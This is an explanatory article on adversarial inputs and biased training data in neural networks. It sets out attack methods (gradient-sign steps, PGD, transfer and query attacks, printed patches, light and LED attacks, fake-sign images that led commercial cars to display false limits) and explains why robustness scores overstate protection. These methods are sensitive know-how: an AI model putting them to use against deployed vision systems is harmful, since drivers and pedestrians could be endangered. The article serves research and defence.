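# Adversarial inputs and biased training data in neural networks, and why explaining a model does not fix them

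## What ordinary training asks of a network and what trust asks

Neural networks are the mathematical functions behind most current image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Programmers write a general formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of writing the system's rules by hand. An automatic procedure called training then tunes those numbers until the formula reproduces a large collection of examples. The result is often very accurate, but it can still fail in two ways that an accuracy figure does not show. First, an attacker can often make the network give a wrong answer by deliberately changing an input slightly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Second, if the training examples were lopsided, the network tends to do well on common cases and badly on rare ones, or to score people differently by sex or race.

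Attacks of this sort are older than modern networks. In 2004, spammers were already getting past statistical filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Among the better-known cases since then, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the other kind of failure in a credit model that maximises a bank's overall profit but turns down creditworthy minority applicants, because decades of discriminatory lending shaped the records it learned from.

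Many people hope that explanation will help with both adversarial inputs and biased training data. They think a person who could see why a network gave its answer would know when to trust it. Judging whether they are right first requires knowing what training optimises, since both failures start there.

### How a network learns

A network might, for example, sort small colour photographs into ten categories. It receives a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by its adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights), adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve or threshold, and repeats this through many layers. Finally, it produces a probability for each category.

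The training set is a collection of inputs with their correct labels. The loss measures how wrong the network is on a single input. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. If the slope for one weight is 2, then lowering the weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. Each training step computes the gradient on a new small, random batch of examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training often takes millions of steps. The basic training of a language model works the same way, with the text so far as the input and the next word, or piece of a word, as the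 label.

Gradient descent reduces the average loss over the training examples. If one kind of example makes up 1% of the training set, it supplies about 1% of the terms in that average at each step.

### Three things one could minimise

Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average over the $n$ training examples as small as possible, a recipe that statisticians call empirical risk minimisation:

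$$R_{\text{average}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Someone who worries about the cases that the network serves worst would choose a different target. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split the data into groups beforehand, take the average loss within each group $g$ of size $n_g$, and minimise the largest of these averages:

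$$R_{\text{group}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Someone who expects an attacker would choose yet another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker add to each input any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$, and assume that the attacker picks the change that raises the loss most. In its version for a finite sample, the quantity to minimise is

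$$R_{\text{attack}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The worst group's loss is always at least as high as the average loss. So is the loss under attack, because the attacker can choose to change nothing. A network with low worst-group loss or low loss under attack therefore also has low average loss. The reverse is not true, as a small example shows.

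Suppose a network sorts 1,000 photographs and gets 950 right, and the 50 it gets wrong are all the photographs of one group. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the average loss is 0.05, which most people would call a good result, but the worst-group loss is 1, the highest possible. If that group had 5 members instead of 50 and the network got everyone else right, the average loss would drop to 0.005 while the worst-group loss stayed at 1. If, in the original example, some permitted change would flip the answer for 900 of the 950 correct photographs, the loss under attack would be 0.95.

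A very low average loss limits how badly a group can fare. A group's loss cannot exceed the overall average divided by the group's share of the data, so guaranteeing an error rate below 10% for a group that makes up 5% of the data requires an overall error rate below 0.5%. The average puts no such limit on the loss under attack, because it depends only on the network's answers at the original inputs, and the attacker uses other inputs near them.

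Real networks show the group gap clearly. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually accompanied a particular label. In the first, most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. In the second, a set of celebrity portraits, most people with blond hair were women. In the third, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and most sentences with words like "never" were contradictions.

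| Dataset | Smallest group | Its share of the training set | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Celebrity portraits | blond men | 0.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Sentence pairs | entailment with a negation word | 0.7% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

In the portraits, accuracy on a group the size of the blond men could rise from 41% to 100%, and average accuracy would rise by only about half a percentage point. Anyone choosing between two networks by average accuracy could easily miss the difference.

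Sagawa and colleagues measured an accuracy of at least 99.9% for every group on the training examples, so by the end of training the average loss and the worst-group loss were both close to zero on that data. The gap between groups appeared only on new inputs. Replacing the average loss with the worst-group loss therefore need not help, and on the portraits it did not, as the worst group's accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The researchers had to stop the network from fitting its training set perfectly before the new objective made a difference there. A formula computed on a sample only estimates performance on cases that nobody has collected yet, and the estimate can be good for the majority and poor for a minority.

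Both alternatives also require someone to specify in advance what to protect. The worst-group formula covers only the groups on its list, and the attack formula covers only changes within the set $S$. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that, under the worst-group formula, the network may fit the mistakes in a group's labels if there are many of them.

Doing well on one of these alternatives does not guarantee doing well on the other. The attack formula is still an average over inputs, so a model can do well on it while doing badly on a small group, and the worst-group formula includes only unaltered inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems built for accuracy alone tend to do worse on both robustness and fairness, while systems built for robustness may be less accurate and less fair.

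### How large a change counts as small

Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Most research on images also requires the change to be small. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated norm, which is a rule for combining a list of changes into a single size.

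Two norms are most commonly used to measure the size of a change to an input. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger pictures, is 4/255. The common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

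These budgets permit quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget, however, would allow a single colour value to change by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Calling a network robust therefore has no definite meaning without a norm and a budget size. Neither norm measures exactly what a human eye notices. Mądry and colleagues adopted L-infinity as a workable substitute for visual similarity and left better measures to future research.

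Two accuracy figures describe a classifier under a fixed budget. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. A cleverer attack might succeed where these failed, so measured robust accuracy is normally an upper limit on the true figure. The benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) exists largely because of this problem. It reports that researchers often overestimated the robustness of their own models, and it tests every model with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack.

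In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 models in that catalogue with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures of things like frogs and trucks in ten categories, the best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, which means it misclassifies about one unaltered picture in 200. The most robust model at the 8/255 budget has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, or about one error in 16. Its robust accuracy is 75.28%, so an attacker can still raise its error rate to about one in four.

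### Two senses of bias

"Bias" causes confusion in this area because people use it both to describe and to condemn. In the descriptive sense, a bias is a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by some attribute of the input. A lending model that gives lower scores to people with past defaults has a bias in this sense, and few would object. If the same model gave lower scores to people of one race than to people of other races with identical records, most people would call the bias unfair, and it would be illegal in many places. We can measure the size of a shift, but whether it is unjust depends on what the decision is for and what people owe one another.

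The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows for both senses in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), noting that bias is not always bad and that harmful bias can arise without prejudice; an unrepresentative sample is enough to cause it.

People who agree that a system should be fair may still disagree about what to measure. Ferrara describes two of the standard tests. Statistical parity requires that the model give favourable decisions to each group at the same rate. Equalised odds requires that wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals each occur at the same rate in every group. Worst-group accuracy measures how often the model is right for the group with the lowest accuracy, not the gap between groups. A network that is right only 60% of the time for every group has no accuracy gap but is still often wrong. Ferrara also warns that a raw gap between groups may come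 from a legitimate factor that differs between them, and that a small gap may hide unequal treatment of people with the same relevant features.

### What official accounts mean by trustworthy

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set out seven requirements for a trustworthy system. They include "technical robustness and safety" and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Explanation falls under a separate requirement, transparency, which says developers must explain a system's decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. The remaining four are human oversight, privacy, accountability and the well-being of society and the environment.

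NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has a similar list of seven characteristics. It includes adversarial examples under "secure and resilient" and has separate entries for "explainable and interpretable" and "fair with harmful bias managed". The list may change, because NIST is revising the framework and in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other topics.

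Neither document presents explanation as a substitute for the other qualities. NIST says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. But it adds that these qualities are hard to check in an opaque system, and that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. Vassilev and colleagues report trade-offs between explainability and robustness against attack.

Explaining a trained network does not by itself make it more robust or fair. None of the three formulas above contains a term for explanation, and producing an explanation leaves the network's parameters unchanged, so its worst-group loss and its loss under attack stay the same. An explanation can help only if someone uses it to recognise a fault and then retrains the network, restricts its use or overrules its answer. For that to happen, the explanation has to identify the real causes of the output, the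 fault has to be visible to someone who was not already looking for it, and somebody has to be able to act on it.

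## How an adversarial input is computed

The formula for the loss under attack contains a maximum over every change the attacker may make. To compute an adversarial example, the attacker searches for that maximum, or at least for a permitted change that raises the loss enough to change the model's answer. The search mainly uses the gradient, as training does, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes one slope per input number. For a photograph, each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value increases. The attacker then changes the colour values in the directions that raise the loss.

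Computing these slopes requires the network's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs.

### From a slow search to a single step

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$, picked a wrong label, and looked for the change with the smallest L2 length that would make the network give that label. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated solutions with a general-purpose optimiser. It found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, the image classifier AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

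Random noise did much less damage than computed changes. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

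$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each input value, and "sign" turns each positive slope into +1 and each negative slope into −1. Every colour value therefore changes by the same amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. An L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ allows each value to change by up to $\varepsilon$, regardless of how much the others change. If the slopes stayed constant for all changes within the budget, no permitted change could raise the loss more.

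Their best-known example is a photograph that a network called GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person could see no difference between the two images. When the researchers fed in the added pattern alone, the top label was "nematode", not "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change to the panda was too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The example therefore shows how the network responds to exact numbers, which differs slightly from an attack that someone could send as an image file. Allowing larger changes removes this limitation.

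### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can matter using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and answers "yes" when the total is above zero. The attacker may change each input by 0.01.

The best strategy is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and together they add

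$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each change. About half of the changes push the score up, half push it down, and they mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

The chosen change moves the score 100 times as far as the random one, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. Both changes are the same size in the L-infinity and L2 norms, so the difference comes entirely from the pattern of signs. The chosen change would flip an input with a score of −0.5 to "yes", while random changes of that size would practically never flip it. With a million inputs and the same weights and budget, the chosen change would move the score by 100 and the random one by about 0.1.

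For a linear model, the single gradient-sign step is exactly the worst permitted change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this step on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the error rate rose to 99%.

### Repeated steps within the budget

A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, so the slopes change as the image changes. A direction that raises the loss at first may lower it further on. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the slopes after each one. Mądry and colleagues made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack:

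$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

In this formula, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ (the projection) moves any image outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each colour value to its permitted range. If a colour value starts at 100 and the budget is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the value must stay between 92 and 108. An attack with a step size of 3 could take it to 103, 106 and then 109, which the projection would cut to 108. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the search from several starting points.

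The extra steps make the attack much more successful. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The one-step attack succeeded on 49.2% of the images, and the attack with ten smaller steps succeeded on 99.6%.

A search like this could still get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were all very similar. The team conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. But the evidence came from only a few images and networks, and some later defences made PGD fail badly.

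### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

The attacks above that raise the loss on the correct label are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer $t$, such as "speed limit 80". The attacker then lowers the loss on that label, which changes the plus sign to a minus, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

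$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

Targeted attacks are generally harder than untargeted ones because they must produce one specific label, while an untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can succeed with any of the 999 incorrect labels.

### Attacks without the parameters

Keeping the parameters secret makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. If the system returns its confidence in each label, the attacker can try a small change, keep it when confidence in the correct label falls, and repeat. If the system returns only the label, the attacker can start from an image that gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong. Both approaches may need thousands of queries, so limiting queries gives some protection.

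An attacker can also compute adversarial examples without querying the target. The attacker trains or downloads a different network, called a surrogate, computes the examples on it, and uses them against the target. This works when the examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples transferred between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

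How well an adversarial input computed on one network works against another depends on the attack and on how similar the two networks are. Wang, Ge and colleagues computed adversarial inputs on ResNet-50 and tried them on VGG-16, which has a broadly similar design, and on ViT, which has a quite different one. The table gives the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
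|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum, slopes averaged over nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Repeated plain steps fool the surrogate more often than a single step does, but they fool the other networks less often because they fit the input to details that only the surrogate has. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reduces this effect, and so does averaging. The perturbation budget here is four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the success rates would be lower under the standard test.

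Targeted attacks transfer less easily. One method in the same comparison produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 every time, but on 6.2% of images for VGG-16 and 0.9% for ViT. The low rates are partly due to the method, since a stronger one reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer better when the surrogate has had adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs recomputed at each step. A public model built to resist attacks can therefore help someone attack other models.

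### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have worked. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines true robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. Nobody can try every change, because at the 8/255 budget each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole-number values, which allows up to about $10^{3780}$ different images. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

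Measured robustness has sometimes far exceeded true robustness. One early defence, defensive distillation, reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time with or without the defence.

A defence can also make PGD fail without making the network more robust. Suppose a network gives its two leading labels scores of 2 and 1. Multiplying all its scores by 100 turns these into 200 and 100 without changing any of the network's answers. But the probability of the leading label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the image where it started. This is an example of gradient masking, where the gradient doesn't help find adversarial examples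 even though they still exist nearby.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD was ineffective against one published CIFAR-10 model because nearly all the slopes were zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate result. They also found that PGD depends heavily on its step size, which researchers had been choosing by hand. A researcher testing a new defence could easily choose a poor step size and unknowingly report a robustness score that was too high.

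Their solution was AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that RobustBench uses. It has four members:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same method with a targeted loss that does not change when someone multiplies all the scores by a constant;
- a targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels;
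- Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail. The settings are the same for every model, so scores are comparable and the defender has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

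Small departures from AutoAttack affect the scores, though less than the original problem did. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, used 40 steps instead of 100 and tested only a quarter of the images, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack. It does not adapt to the defence it is testing, so an attacker who studies a particular defence may do better.

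### Patches, signs and light

An attacker who targets a camera can't control the exact pixels, because distance, viewing angle, lighting and the printer all alter the pattern before it reaches the network. Attackers therefore simulate many such variations and look for a pattern that raises the average loss across them. The budget is also different, since a printed patch can be obvious to anyone who looks at it, as long as it covers a limited area or passes for a sticker or graffiti.

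*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews many such attacks. Researchers have printed altered stop signs that a detector consistently labelled as something else, and patches that hide pedestrians from infrared cameras. Other attacks rely on light. In one experiment, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier classify a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. An attack called GhostStripe uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes across the sign. Another attack uses reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and light up in a car's headlights at night.

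Most of these results come from research models and controlled conditions. For example, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested its sign patches on A4 printouts, which are much smaller than real traffic signs. Commercial systems are harder to study because manufacturers do not publish their models, so an outside attacker usually has to rely on transfer.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the US. They used three published methods for making a sign undetectable and computed each on two surrogate models. They tested each car only on the sign types it supported, stop signs or speed limit signs or both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign type, method and surrogate model. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour and checked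 whether the car displayed it. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

A design feature that the researchers found in three of the four cars may explain the gap. Once one of these cars detected a sign, even for a second, it kept the sign in memory until it had driven past, including when the researchers then hid the sign for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there were ten independent moments and the attack worked 90% of the time at each, it would hide the sign for the whole approach only about 35% of the time. The researchers also had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the code, but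 this probably does not explain the gap, since their versions did about as well as the published ones or better against the original research models.

The same memory makes an attack with a fake sign easier, because one false detection is enough. If a fake sign had a 10% chance of being detected at each of ten independent moments, it would succeed about 65% of the time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind of attack on cars from two leading brands. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector reads as a traffic sign. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of the drives. In a separate survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign.

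These two sets of results are compatible, since they concern different goals, different attack methods and probably different cars. A high success rate on a research model is weak evidence about any particular commercial car, but the low average in the first study does not show that commercial cars are safe. One of the two attacks that always worked on the vulnerable car had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper. Both studies measured what appeared on the car's display and did not show that a car would brake or speed up. Ma and colleagues did test how a car would respond, but only in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made the car stop every time.

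### Searching over words

Text is a sequence of separate words or tokens (pieces of words), so an attacker has to replace, add or remove whole ones and can't shift a word slightly in the direction that raises the loss, as they can with a pixel's brightness. A typical attack on a text classifier first ranks the words by how much each affects the output, then replaces the most important ones with synonyms until the label changes. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that this greedy search often gets stuck, so later attacks keep a population of altered sentences and recombine the best ones, or use a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context.

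An attacker can still use gradients to choose which replacements to try, but must then test them on the model. The budget is also harder to define. Limiting the number of changed words does not guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning, since adding a single "not" can reverse it. A different answer from the classifier may then be correct.

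## Why small changes to an input change the answer

An attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change an input, but the gradient does not explain why such a small change is enough. A network that labels 95% of new photographs correctly has evidently learned something about frogs and trucks, yet it can label a frog as a truck after a change that looks nothing like a truck. Researchers have proposed many explanations but, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge, have not agreed on one. A good explanation also has to account for the transfer of adversarial inputs between networks.

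### Networks that behave too much like straight lines

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up. Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. The part is usually a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space and bends where a unit switches on or off. If the changes an attacker is allowed to make cross only a few bends, their effects still add up roughly as they would in a linear model.

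The success of the one-step attack is evidence for this view. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a handwritten digit steadily further along the gradient-sign direction and found that the network's scores changed almost linearly. The network gave wrong answers over a wide range of distances, so an attacker needs only roughly the right direction, not one exact point. This would explain why adversarial inputs transfer between networks, since networks that learn similar weights from similar data would be vulnerable in the same directions.

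To test the idea, they computed adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored template. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the RBF network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time, still far above the 11% expected from random guessing among the nine wrong digits. The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits computed against it directly, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%.

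Networks are less linear than the linearity explanation requires. If a network were linear across the whole range of allowed changes, no attack could beat the single gradient-sign step, yet ten smaller steps do far better. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption with an algorithm that finds every bend in a network's output along a straight line through the input space. Lines in the gradient-sign direction crossed significantly more bends than lines in random directions. Networks trained for robustness had fewer bends than ordinary ones, the opposite of what one would expect if linearity were the problem. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) also cites earlier work in which researchers trained linear classifiers that resist attack. So near-linearity probably allows attackers to find adversarial examples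 with little computation, but it does not determine which networks have them.

### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.01 in pictures of cats and −0.01 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so that its sign gives the right answer practically every time. Suppose also that ear shape averages +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so that its sign is right about 89% of the time. Training that rewards only accuracy will favour the texture. An attacker who can shift either quantity by 0.03 can reverse the texture's sign in almost every picture, but the sign of the ear shape will still be right about 88% of the time.

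Formally, Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature $f$ as any function that turns an input into a number, and write the two possible labels $y$ as +1 and −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

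The texture passes only the left-hand test. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust and claim that ordinary photographs are full of them.

In the main experiment, the researchers picked a new label at random for each CIFAR-10 training picture. Using an ordinary trained network, they computed a small change to the picture that made this network give it the new label. They then put the altered pictures, with their new labels, into a new training set. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. For example, a frog that the network now called a truck was labelled "truck", although a person would still see a frog.

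They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In the training set, pictures of trucks were labelled "truck" only by chance, but the pictures labelled "truck" consistently contained the slight pattern that the attack adds to make a network classify a picture as a truck. That pattern also occurs in pictures of real trucks.

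In a second version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so what a person could see in the picture never matched the label, even by chance. A network that relied on this visible content would do worse than chance on the real test, but the trained network scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with systematically wrong ones.

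Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting with a network that had undergone adversarial training. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's last hidden layer. Because the starting picture was unrelated, whatever the robust network ignored would carry no information about the label. Ordinary training on these new pictures produced a network with substantial accuracy on adversarial versions of the original test set. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate on unaltered pictures but had almost no robustness. Since the training method was the same in both cases, the difference came from the data.

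This account explains well why an attack made for one network can also fool another. Two networks trained on photographs of the same kinds of things will find many of the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures.

The relabelling experiment proves that brittle, predictive patterns exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that these patterns account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point out that some examples do not fit. The researcher Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and that teach a new network nothing useful. Clean data also may not be enough to make a network robust. Li and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*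 (2023) that networks trained on robust features remain highly fragile under stronger attacks.

If the account is even partly right, it limits what explanation can do. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and true to the model. For example, a heat map that highlights the cat's ears would reassure the reader but leave out the texture the model also uses.

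### Too few examples or too few parameters

A network might also be fragile because it was trained on too few examples. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues for an idealised problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. Very few examples can be enough to classify these points accurately, but accuracy under attack requires a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the training method. For a CIFAR-10 picture, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. A model trained on few examples has small errors in all its weights. The effects of these errors mostly cancel on a typical input, but an attacker can change the input so that they add up.

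Bubeck and Sellke made a similar argument about network size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Fitting $n$ examples takes roughly $n$ parameters. For a broad class of data, fitting noisy examples smoothly, so that the output never changes steeply as the input changes, takes roughly $n \times d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 dimensions, that would be about 154 million parameters, or fewer if the pictures vary in fewer than 3,072 directions.

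Both results describe what robustness requires, but not how to produce it. A network with 154 million parameters can be smooth, but ordinary training does not encourage smoothness. The results have some practical support. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* refers to evidence that more capacity alone can help, and the best current defences train on large numbers of computer-generated images. But those defences also use adversarial training, so their success may not be due to the data alone. Neither theorem does much to explain why adversarial inputs transfer between networks or why two networks give the same wrong label.

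### Regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues start from a different oddity, that networks confidently recognise objects in images that contain none. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found this in 2014, when they fed random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network gave one of the ten categories a probability above one half 93.4% of the time.

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence:

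$$M_c = \left\{x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9\right\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To explore the set for "cat", they started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was 90% sure of a cat, and repeated this many times. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images differed from one another. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their $D$ principal directions, it is

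$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three directions with equal variance give 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

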